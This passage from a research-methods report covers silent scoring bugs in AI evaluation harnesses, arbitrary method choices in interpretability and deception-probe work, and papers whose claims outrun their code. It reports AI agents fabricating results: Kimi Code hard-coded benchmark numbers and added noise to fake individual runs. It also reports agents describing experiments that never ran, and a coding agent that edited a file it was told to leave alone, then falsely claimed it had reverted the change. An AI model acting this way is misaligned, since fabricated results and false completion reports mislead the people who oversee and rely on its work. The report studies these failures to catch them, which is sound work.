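A parser then extracts the answer from the model's text. If another language model does the grading, a second parser has to extract its verdict. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user pushes back. In its first run, the verdict parser matched parts of words, so it counted "incorrect" as "correct". The run produced 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect", which would have meant that a very small model had initially got every trivia question right.

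Grading code often relies on assumptions about the data. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that give too little information to answer, so the right response is some version of "unknown". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* that the code for a widely used version of BBQ in the LM Eval harness assumed the "unknown" answers sat at fixed positions in a list. On a dataset that arranged them differently, the code misclassified more than 8,000 answers.

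A grader can also compute the wrong formula. Zhao and colleagues cite a function for measuring how well a model outlines objects in images. It divided the overlap between the model's outline and the true one by the area of the true outline alone, instead of by the total area that the two cover. If an object covers 100 pixels and the model marks those 100 plus 100 more, the correct score is 0.5, but this function would return a perfect 1.

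Aggregation errors come mostly from missing grades. *Rollout Cards* (2026) examined 50 public code repositories for seven ways of losing data silently. In one, the code records a grading error as a score of zero, so the average treats it like a genuine zero. In another, the code averages only the runs that reached the final step and doesn't record how many did not. In the safety tests in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), Claude, acting as the grader, refused to score two of the six questions, whatever the tested model had answered. The report still gave a safety average, without indicating that it came from four questions.

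Finally, the harness can store the wrong results. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, built a 3,700-line harness to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. It had parts in two programming languages, Python and Go, and a default value in one part masked the verdict computed by the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Unit tests (which check one piece of code at a time), integration tests (which check several pieces together) and inspection of the output all missed the bug. Gilda and Gilda found it only by carefully searching the database.

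Training logs can be just as misleading. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) documents a bug in TRL, a library for training language models, that corrupted model updates while the logged metrics still looked plausible.

### Twenty unreadable verdicts

Suppose a researcher has 100 transcripts, 40 of which are deceptive, and asks a language model to grade them. The code cannot parse the grader's reply for 20 transcripts, 12 of which are deceptive. It stores all 20 as honest.

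The other 80 transcripts include 28 deceptive ones. If the grader judged all 80 correctly, the harness reports a deception rate of 28% instead of the true 40%. The obvious fix, excluding the 20 failures, raises the rate to 35%, which is still too low.

| What happens to the 20 transcripts | Calculation | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| The code stores them as honest | 28 ÷ 100 | 28% |
| The code leaves them out | 28 ÷ 80 | 35% |
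| A person grades them correctly | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| The code stores them as deceptive | 48 ÷ 100 | 48% |

Leaving out the unreadable cases would bias the results because they aren't a random sample. 60% of them are deceptive, compared with 35% of the others. Failures in real evaluations are often uneven too. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that one grader produced readable replies in most settings but often failed when it had to reason step by step in Greek. Some graders also returned correctly formatted but empty replies, which a parser would accept. In safety research, a grader may be most likely to refuse to grade especially harmful transcripts, which are the ones that matter most.

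The bug can also reverse a comparison. If a second model deceives users in 32% of transcripts and the code can read every verdict on it, the first model looks safer because its measured rate is 28%, although its true rate is 40%.

Even without grading the 20 transcripts by hand, the researcher can say that the rate lies between 28%, if all of them are honest, and 48%, if all are deceptive. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar range for cases where a safety grader changes its verdict, but its lower end leaves out failures like these and so can be too high. In this example it would be 35%, even though the true rate could be 28%.

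A range this wide isn't much use, so it is better to have few parsing failures. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reparsed all 486,620 of its grader's replies and found that fewer than 0.01% needed a more lenient parser, so few that it hardly matters how the code treats them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used a rule set in advance to label unreadable verdicts "unknown" and count them as safety failures. It also tried counting them as passes or excluding them, and the results were identical in both cases.

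### The audit of HAL and τ²-bench

The most detailed account of silent scoring bugs is Yangze Liu's *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), which examines two public leaderboards with unusually careful maintainers. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, runs many models through shared benchmarks and publishes its logs. τ²-bench tests customer-service agents. Liu recomputed parts of both from their published files, without running any agents, and found four errors.

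The first error concerns which episodes HAL graded. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on it with two scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The Tool-Calling scaffold was specific to this benchmark, while HAL's Generalist scaffold was meant for many. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the Generalist's success rate was 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling's, which suggested that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces its accuracy.

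But the benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a closing tool, for example to transfer the customer to a person, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a final message and exited before either happened. As a result, HAL graded 98% of the Tool-Calling episodes but only 51% of the Generalist ones, and stored the rest as failures.

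Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the benchmark's rule to every episode. The Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, level with Tool-Calling. Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have been no better than counting them as failures. If all the recorded successes came from the 51% of episodes that were graded, the success rate among those was about 0.59, which is further from 0.43 than the published 0.30.

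The tie is less impressive than it sounds because most of the gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up, which the benchmark marks as passed whenever the database is unchanged at the end. The same generous rule applied to Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair. But on tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist improved only from 0.28 to 0.33. It still trails Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, and ties overall because of clear leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The evidence for the bug itself is much stronger, since in 23 of the ungraded episodes the agent made the required change and HAL recorded a failure.

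The second error doubled many of the reported costs. HAL's logging software recorded some model calls twice, once in an outer layer of code and once in an inner layer, and the cost column included both. Costs were exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when the real cost was $74.99. Because the error doubled only some costs, it distorted comparisons between runs and the trade-off between cost and accuracy that HAL exists to measure. HAL's team had removed the duplicate calls when preparing transcripts for its own analysis, but not when calculating costs.

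The third error made the logs include actions the agent never took. To check an episode, the grader carries out the correct actions in the same simulated environment and compares the results, but the environment added these actions to the agent's list. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the log showed the complete correct solution. Anyone who trained a model on these logs, or studied them for signs of misbehaviour, would have been working partly with the grader's actions.

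The fourth error arises when someone grades old τ²-bench transcripts with newer code. Liu found three versions of this problem:

- In the banking tasks, an announced and correct fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- In the airline tasks, a new release changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks without warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Regrading changed 77 of 800 results, some in each direction.
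- In the telecom tasks, the code recognised a certain type of run by looking for one agent's name. Four files used a closely related name, so the code rebuilt their environment without the simulated customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program warned about individual calls but still printed a final score.

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. According to the notes, some costs are overstated, the Generalist's scores are a lower bound, and users should remove the grader's actions from the logs. The published numbers and archives are unchanged. By 3 November, the maintainers of the two underlying benchmarks had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

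Liu's own code also had a silent bug. The first version of the audit counted an episode as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the log, so it missed 73 episodes in which they came in the middle. Liu published a correction in November.

These tests measure capability, and a similar bug could be worse in a safety test. HAL stored a missing grade as zero, which made the agent look less capable. In a test where 1 marks a harmful action and 0 marks a safe one, the same default would make an ungraded agent look safe.

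### What users report about harnesses

Liu expects other leaderboards to contain similar errors, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Zhao and colleagues studied 57 open-source harnesses and 16,560 problems users had reported on GitHub. They classified a sample by hand and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify the rest.

Only 8.3% of the reports concerned code that ran but computed the wrong result. Missing features, poor documentation and missing input checks were much more common. Of the reports about wrong results, 43% arose when the harness scored individual answers and another 11% when it combined scores. The share of reports about wrong results was highest among harnesses that test a single capability, a group that includes tests of adversarial safety (16.8% in the study's chart, 11.9% in its text). The study attributes the high share to specialised scoring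 code having fewer other implementations to compare against.

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often harnesses have bugs. Users notice a crash when they run into it, but they can miss a silent bug and never report it. The true proportion of scoring bugs is therefore probably higher than 8.3%. In one case, LM Eval gave a model near-perfect scores for summarising documents, and a user discovered the bug only by comparing the scores with published results.

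Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) report any uncertainty around their scores, and five can warn users when a score drops between runs. Reporting uncertainty is good practice, but it doesn't protect against silent bugs. In the 100-transcript example, a standard 95% confidence interval around the reported 28% runs from about 19% to 37%, which excludes the 40% that correct code would have found.

### Whether agents wrote the faulty code

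In most of these cases, it is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code. Liu attributes the leaderboard errors to components that each made sense but interacted badly, and Zhao and colleagues classify reports by cause, not by who wrote the code. The cases therefore show how scoring code fails, but not whether agents make it fail more often.

No one seems to have published a rate of silent bugs in AI-written evaluation or interpretability code. The closest measurement comes from finance. *MintEval* (2026) asked models to turn written descriptions of trading strategies into programs, then compared each program's trades with those of a reference version. Of 200 programs by Claude Opus 5.5 that an AI code reviewer had judged, 55 (27.5%) ran without error but traded differently from the reference. For the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, the share was 73.6%. The reviewer, which read the code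 without running it, approved all of these programs.

In interpretability, *The Story is Not the Science* reports that 23.3% of projects failed a check on whether the implementation matched the plan. The check covers whole projects, so it also counts departures from the plan that are unrelated to scoring.

Neither figure applies directly to scoring code. A scoring function is usually shorter than a trading strategy, and its author can describe it more precisely. But an evaluation may contain dozens of scoring functions. If each had a 2% chance of a silent bug, independently of the others, a project with 30 of them would have a 45% chance of containing at least one such bug.

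### Tests for scoring code

The easiest test is to give the scoring code inputs whose correct scores are known. For the deception grader, a researcher could write a few replies by hand, especially ones the code might mislabel, and check how it labels each one.

| Grader's reply | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "Clearly deceptive" | Deceptive |
| "Not deceptive" | Honest |
| "Deceptive? No." | Honest |
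| An empty reply | Ungraded |
| A refusal to judge the transcript | Ungraded |
| Correct formatting, but no verdict | Ungraded |

If an agent wrote the scoring code, a person should choose or at least check the labels, because an agent that misunderstood the task could make the same mistake in both the code and its test.

Deliberately wrong answers are just as important. The parser that read "incorrect" as "correct" would have passed any test that used only correct answers, but failed as soon as someone gave it a wrong one. For a probe, the researcher can shuffle the labels on the test transcripts and check that the AUROC falls close to 0.5. If it stays at 0.9, the code is not using the labels as intended. However, a script that consistently mislabels "Clearly deceptive" as honest would still pass this shuffling test.

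Even when nobody knows the correct score, it may be clear how the score should change. Zhao and colleagues recommend writing tests that check for the expected change. For instance, marking extra pixels outside an object should lower the score for outlining it. The faulty image function would have failed that test. Implausible results are another warning sign. The sycophancy study found its parser bug because the scores showed a small model answering every trivia question correctly, which it could not plausibly have done.

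A test has to run a wrong answer through the whole harness and check the stored record. Gilda and Gilda's bug lay between two components, and their integration tests missed it. They would probably have found it by running a script that was certain to fail and then looking in the database for a failure.

Every score should come with its graded fraction, the share of cases that received a real grade. "28% deceptive, 80 of 100 graded" would prompt a reader to ask about the other 20 cases. Liu argues that "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped anyone from drawing conclusions about HAL's Generalist. After finding the two unscored safety questions, the *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* team changed its report to show the number of graded answers beside each score, along with a count of the grader's refusals.

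Some bugs only become visible when someone independently recomputes the score from the raw answers. Rerunning the original code will reproduce the same mistake. Someone who hasn't seen that code should write the second version from the written description of the metric. If agents write both versions, they may share a misunderstanding, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, though a disagreement is still informative.

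Recomputing scores is much easier if the harness stores the model's answers separately from their grades. The sycophancy study did this, so fixing its parser meant repeating only the grading calls, about 1,000 per model. That took minutes, whereas generating the answers again would have taken hours.

The same approach works for the software that runs the model. A researcher can run a few prompts through both the fast program and a slower reference implementation, then compare the outputs. EKKA, a tool built by Gu and colleagues, also compares the activations at each stage to find where the two programs diverge. On a set of 17 known bugs, its top three candidates included the faulty component 80% of the time on the first attempt, at about $30 per case. The reference can be wrong too, so someone still has to work out which program caused a mismatch. Zhao and colleagues cite a case in which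 Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test through vLLM but only 0.070 through Hugging Face's library, which is often the reference.

Last, researchers should publish every score with the exact versions of the grading code, the test data, the model and the software that ran it, along with settings such as the prompt template. When any of these changes, they should regrade a fixed set of old answers and publish which results changed. Liu also suggests that regrading should stop with an error if too many replayed actions fail, which would have caught the telecom bug. For archives that people have already downloaded, Liu proposes including a file of known errors in the dataset, since someone who copied the numbers months earlier won't see a note on a website.

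## Method choices made without a stated reason

Tests of scoring code can show that a harness computes what its author intended, but not whether the author had a good reason for that choice. Suppose the agent in the probe example reads activations at layer 20, averages them over each response and uses one random seed. The code does this correctly, and the write-up may list the settings. But if another layer could change the AUROC and nobody has explained why the agent should use layer 20, the choice of layer is an unjustified convention.

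### What counts as a reason

A choice that can't affect the result, such as the name of an output file, needs no justification. *The Story is Not the Science* checks whether a project justifies all its key design choices and its intermediate conclusions. Of the projects examined, 23.3% failed, but this figure doesn't measure only unjustified method choices. One project failed partly because its thresholds were arbitrary and partly because it claimed strong support for a result that its own numbers contradicted.

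Many method choices are defaults across a field. A default makes results easier to compare, and the author can't have picked it to make this particular result look better. But its popularity doesn't show that it suits the question. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes with a pair of prompts from earlier work, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. On one set of questions that put models under pressure to lie, the default probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. A prompt pair about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, though the team identified that pair by its score on the same questions. An agent that justifies its prompts by citing the earlier work has therefore given only a weak reason.

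Limited computing power is a good reason to run only one seed, but it doesn't show that one is enough. The author should state the limit and make weaker claims. In one project in *The Story is Not the Science*, human judges criticised an agent for switching to a different model, GPT-2 Medium, without justification. The code showed that the agent switched only after the first model failed to load, a good reason that readers couldn't have learned from the write-up.

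Some authors disclose a choice without defending it. This is less harmful than not disclosing it, because readers know what to vary if they doubt the result. A defence is most convincing when the choice made the author's results look worse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends its method for testing explanations, and reports that another method gave good scores much more easily but led to unsatisfying explanations.

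### The first 20 examples and the unexplained circuit

Two agent-run projects in *The Story is Not the Science* show how method choices made without a stated reason get into interpretability work. Both concern circuits, the sets of model components that researchers believe do particular tasks.

The first agent studied how a model predicts acronyms, such as "CEO" from "Chief Executive Officer". To evaluate its circuit, it computed a correlation of 0.66 on only the first 20 examples, and did not mention in its report that it had left out the rest. An AI evaluator repeated the work on the full dataset, got 0.72, and noticed the discrepancy in all three of its runs, but the human judge missed it.

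Using only the first 20 examples made the circuit look slightly worse, so the agent wasn't choosing the sample to flatter its result. The bigger problem is imprecision, since a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.85 if each example contributes one pair of values. The first 20 may also be unrepresentative if the dataset is ordered. If the report had said that the agent used every example, this would have been a paper-artifact mismatch.

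The second agent looked for the circuit that a model uses to handle unanswerable questions, and chose a circuit size without explaining why. Removing (ablating) the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, yet the agent claimed that the circuit was important. A different size might have given a better circuit or confirmed that there was nothing to find. The human judge noted only that the justification was insufficient, while the AI evaluator pointed to both the size and the failed comparison.

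### Choices that move interpretability results

When researchers ablate a component of a language model, they can replace its output with zero, its average output, its output on a different prompt, or random noise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary because it isn't inherently neutral for the model, and repeats its main experiments with averages.

The value used to replace a removed component's output can determine whether a method appears to work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to find backup components, which take over when others fail. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.603 when the replacement values were zeros and 0.753 when they were averages. The paper's proposed method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements tested, so its success doesn't depend on this choice.

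The choice of metric can matter just as much. Researchers often report a circuit's faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as follows:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

Suppose a model has to choose between two names. The full model favours the right name by a margin of 4, the circuit alone by a margin of 1, and the fully ablated model by 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 25% when measured by margin. But if the circuit's margin is positive on every prompt, it always picks the right name, as the full model does, while the ablated model is right half the time, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100% when measured by accuracy.

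Researchers must also choose which tokens (words or parts of words) to read activations from. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes several conventions, including reading a fixed position such as the last token and averaging over the response, and notes that each assumes something about where the signal is. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this choice for steering, in which researchers add a vector built from activations to change a model's behaviour. They varied only the text and tokens they read activations from, and measured how often steering succeeded across three models.

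| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Probing the last token works better when the text contains only the prompt, and averaging over tokens works better when the text also includes the answer, so neither is a safe default. A method that works for most models can also fail on one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to test whether six models represent the difference between a test and real use. With the last token, five models gave their best results in middle or late layers, but the probe for Nemotron3-49B was near chance in all but the first few layers. The paper therefore also reports results for that model using an average over tokens.

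For deception probes, the token position seems to matter much less. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. They then fixed the layer and the tokens and studied prompts. Their results are a good reason to do so, but only within the three layers and five ways of selecting tokens they tried.

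Circuit size usually depends on how important a component must be to be included, and the importance scores depend on earlier choices. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) looked for the circuit that a small Llama model uses to name a year later than a given one. Changing two settings shrank the circuit from 28 connections to 10, and the two versions shared only three. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so the disagreement rate gives no reason to prefer either.

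Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to details of ablation. The largest test of such method choices is *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which varied seven choices at once, using only options from published software, for a total of 15,840 combinations. Mahale used each combination to analyse how one small model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A fixed program then turned each resulting circuit into a short claim about which layers contribute most and how widely the contributions are spread.

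Only 7,561 combinations of the seven method choices produced a circuit. Two of these combinations, picked at random, led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was that the early layers were responsible, and the second most common was that the late layers were. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%.

These figures probably overstate how often two real analysts would disagree, because Mahale counts every combination equally, whereas analysts tend to use a few popular ones. Much of the disagreement also comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate was about 27%. That is still high for a claim as basic as which part of the model performs the task, though it comes from one model and one task.

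Mahale found that the circuits got different prompts right and agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that different circuits carry out the same computation, which would make their disagreement superficial. Mahale's finding is evidence against that reading.

### Agents that analyse the same data

Human researchers often reach different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Researchers can now run such experiments at little cost by giving the same data to many AI agents.

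In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the football one. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as invalid, but even the approved ones disagreed, on one dataset about the direction of the effect. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Agents whose prompt urged them to search for support backed the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

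Often a single method choice explains most of the disagreement between agents' results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation. Both measures are legitimate, so a code reviewer would find no error in the choice of either one, even if the agent gave no reason for it.

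The spread of results was almost unchanged after a round of peer review by other AI agents. It shrank sharply within some groups when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

Agreement between agents can be misleading too. All 150 agents fitted the same kind of trend line, although 58% of human teams in an earlier study used a different approach. The instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) concludes more generally that agreement among copies of one model shows that its results are stable, not that independent evidence confirms them.

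None of these experiments involved interpretability or safety tests. But Mahale's results suggest that circuit analysis leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

### Fifty-four analyses

Suppose an agent tests whether a group of components helps a model deceive users, when in fact it doesn't. The agent can choose among 3 baselines (the values that replace the components), 3 metrics, 3 thresholds and 2 token positions, which makes 54 possible analyses.

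Each analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If the analyses were independent, the chance that all 54 would correctly find nothing is 0.95^54, or about 6%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 94%. An agent that runs all 54 and reports only the best result would therefore almost always report an effect, even if none existed.

The 54 analyses are correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be if they were independent. They all use the same model and transcripts, so an odd batch of transcripts affects them all. Components that pass a strict threshold also pass a looser one. If all 54 always gave the same answer, the chance of a false positive would be 5%. If they were equivalent to ten independent analyses, it would be 40%.

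The agent could allow for this by making the threshold for each analysis 54 times stricter, but it would then miss many real effects. A better method is to shuffle the labels "honest" and "deceptive", run all 54 analyses and record the strongest result. Repeating this many times shows the agent how strong a result chance alone tends to produce. This method accounts for the correlation between the analyses, and it takes little compute if only the scoring has to be repeated.

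Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, observed this kind of selection. Each agent received a prior belief, such as that immigration reduces support for welfare, and tried 100 analyses before choosing one to report. In the first round of ten, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew in later rounds, and grew again when they chose what to report. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

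The final reports gave little sign of this. Across four topics, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 analyses, and most human experts agreed for 78% of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 the agent had left out. One agent's whole search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### Logs, plans and sensitivity analyses

The easiest remedy is for the agent to log each choice, its reason, the alternatives and the number of analyses it ran. Such a log would have revealed the 20 examples and the model that failed to load. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their prompts, since asking the agent to find supporting evidence can change the result.

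An agent can only log what it recognises as a choice. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from one set of AI analyses did not fit the fixed list that researchers had prepared. Software defaults are especially easy to miss because they needn't appear in the agent's code. A log also doesn't show whether a choice mattered.

A second remedy is preregistration, which prevents researchers from picking the best of 54 analyses by fixing the plan before they see the results. Natarajan and colleagues show how much such a choice can raise a score. Their default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single probe, chosen using separate examples, scored 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing its score gave 0.797. They present this as a ceiling, and some of the gain may be real because different kinds of deception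 may need different probes. But a write-up that reported only 0.797 would make the method look much better than it is.

Mahale published the plan with a timestamp, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome and kept a dated record of every deviation. When an agent writes the plan, the timestamp has to come from a system the agent can't edit, because otherwise it could write the plan after running the experiment.

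A preregistered plan can turn out badly, as when Mahale's threshold rule produced no circuit for 52% of the combinations. Preregistration also suits exploratory work poorly, and it doesn't cover choices that the researchers made while preparing the plan. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) froze its research agent after a pilot run, then reported the pilot and all four runs that followed. It counted the pilot through a disclosed amendment. But the freeze came after 13 development runs, in which changing a sentence or two of the instructions coincided with large shifts in the questions the agent chose. A plan that commits to zero ablation also prevents the agent from switching later, but doesn't show what results mean ablation would have produced.

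A sensitivity analysis can show how much a result depends on a method choice by repeating the work with other reasonable choices and reporting all the results. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, where 1 means identical, and their own circuits averaged 0.56.

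Gao and Xiao used AI agents to test alternative method choices in ten published management, finance and economics studies. One agent listed the possible choices, another judged which were valid, a third ran the analyses and a fourth checked the code. The median cost per paper was $56, and the median agent time was 3.2 hours. The direction of the published effect usually stayed the same, but its statistical significance often did not. In two papers, no valid combination of choices supported the published conclusion.

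In interpretability, trying 54 versions of a probe takes little compute once the activations are stored. If each version requires running a model for ten minutes, all 54 take nine hours, and a large model could make this impractical. A team can then do what Natarajan and colleagues did and use a smaller experiment to find out which choices matter before varying those in full.

Deciding which choices are reasonable is harder. Gao and Xiao's agents proposed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. An author could dismiss options that undercut a preferred answer, and including poor options could make a sound result look fragile. Gao and Xiao's system therefore fixes the list of options before it produces any estimates. A team could do the same for the deception probe by having a person approve the list of prompt pairs, layers and token positions before the agent sees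 any test scores.

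## Write-ups that claim more than the code and results show

Logs, plans and sensitivity analyses help readers only if they describe what the agent did. An agent can claim it ran five seeds when it ran one, or describe an ablation it planned but never ran, so someone has to check the write-up against the code and results.

### Forms of mismatch

The easiest mismatch to find between a paper and its results is a reported number that appears in none of the output files. If a paper reports a probe AUROC of 0.93 and the only score file contains 0.88, a text search for 0.93 will reveal the error in seconds.

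Methods that the agent described but never coded take longer to find. If the write-up says the agent balanced the training transcripts by topic, then showing that the agent didn't means reading all the code that prepares the data, since the balancing could be anywhere in it.

When an agent drafts a paper from its plan, the write-up can easily report an experiment that never ran, which creates a mismatch with the code and results. Dropping a planned experiment is not an error in itself, because researchers often do so for good reasons.

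A conclusion can also contradict correct numbers. One agent wrote "strongly supports" beside a circuit performance of −4.2%. If this was a faithfulness score, the circuit did slightly worse than the model with everything ablated. A program that only compares numbers with output files would not detect this contradiction.

### READMEs and instruction files

A project's README, code comments and agent instruction files can disagree with its code, just as a paper can. Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, explain to coding agents how the project works. An agent has no memory of earlier sessions, so it loads the instruction file at the start of each one and generally treats it as true.

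*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. The instruction files mention folders and files 41,090 times. A program could not find 5.3% of these paths, but a manual check of a sample showed that fewer than half of the missing paths were real errors. That puts the real error rate at about 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for READMEs in the same projects. When moving code left a path out of date, developers fixed 61% of the affected mentions, mostly in the same commit as the move.

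The rules in these files were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may import code from which others, and confirmed that 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. The violations were usually in older code, and nearly all of these 33 rules stayed broken. The true share is probably higher, because the import checker had missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. Many of the rules seem to describe the structure a team wants its code to have.

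A false rule could hide a serious error in a research project. Suppose a rule in an instruction file bars training code from loading the held-out transcripts, but an older script already loads them. An agent that relies on the file instead of checking the script may then write in the paper that the test set was separate. The study doesn't cover research code or measure anything about comments, though it cites earlier work showing that comments lag behind code.

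Agents can also make false claims when they report that work is finished. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub. In one, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then claimed to have undone the change and found no remaining differences, although the change was still there. Such reports show that false completion messages happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the sessions that went well.

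### The 117 papers of ResearchArena

The best measurements for whole papers come from ResearchArena, a simple setup that lets coding agents do research with little guidance. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, including interpretability, for 117 papers in total. For each paper, the agent chose an idea, planned and ran the experiments, wrote the paper and revised its own work. The whole project cost about $9 per paper.

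The agents' writing guidelines required every number in the paper to match the experiment results exactly and every reference to be real. Two of the authors then reviewed each paper alongside its code, logs and output files.

| Share of each agent's 39 papers with | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers or settings that disagree with the artifacts | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake references, including real works with wrong details | 8% | 36% | 72% |
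| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments that depart from the plan or the paper | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The mismatch rates correspond to 2, 12 and 30 papers, for a total of 44 out of 117 (38%). They count papers, so a paper with one wrong setting counts the same as one with invented results. The rates are also imprecise because there are only 39 papers per agent. Codex's 5% is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, but the gap between Codex and Kimi Code is far too large to be due to chance.

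Kimi Code produced the most blatant cases. For a paper on adapting image classifiers, it hard-coded the benchmark results and added random variation to them to generate the results of individual runs. The published figures closely matched the hard-coded numbers. Other analyses in the paper had no code or logs. Claude Code's mismatches were usually narrower. One of its papers reports testing compiler optimisations on 87 programs, but the artifacts support only 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may inflate their claims when experiments produce weak evidence.

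Codex largely avoided mismatches, partly because it attempted less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and it often presented its work as a pilot study. That label is honest, but Zhang and colleagues still class 41% of its papers as underpowered, meaning the experiments were too limited, for example because they used one small dataset or one random seed. Codex's average review score fell slightly when it repeated the work in eight fields with more computing power, using eight much faster processors.

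Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time per paper, about 4 hours compared with 7 for Codex and 13 for Claude Code. This makes a paper likely to describe work that nobody did. Under the guidelines, agents had to expand their original proposal into the paper instead of writing the paper from scratch, which may have added to the problem. A proposal describes experiments before they are run, so the agent has to remember to correct the text whenever the plan changes.

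The study doesn't report mismatch rates by field. The nine interpretability papers received review scores close to the average, which gives no reason to think agents report interpretability work more faithfully than other work.

### Reviews with and without the artifacts

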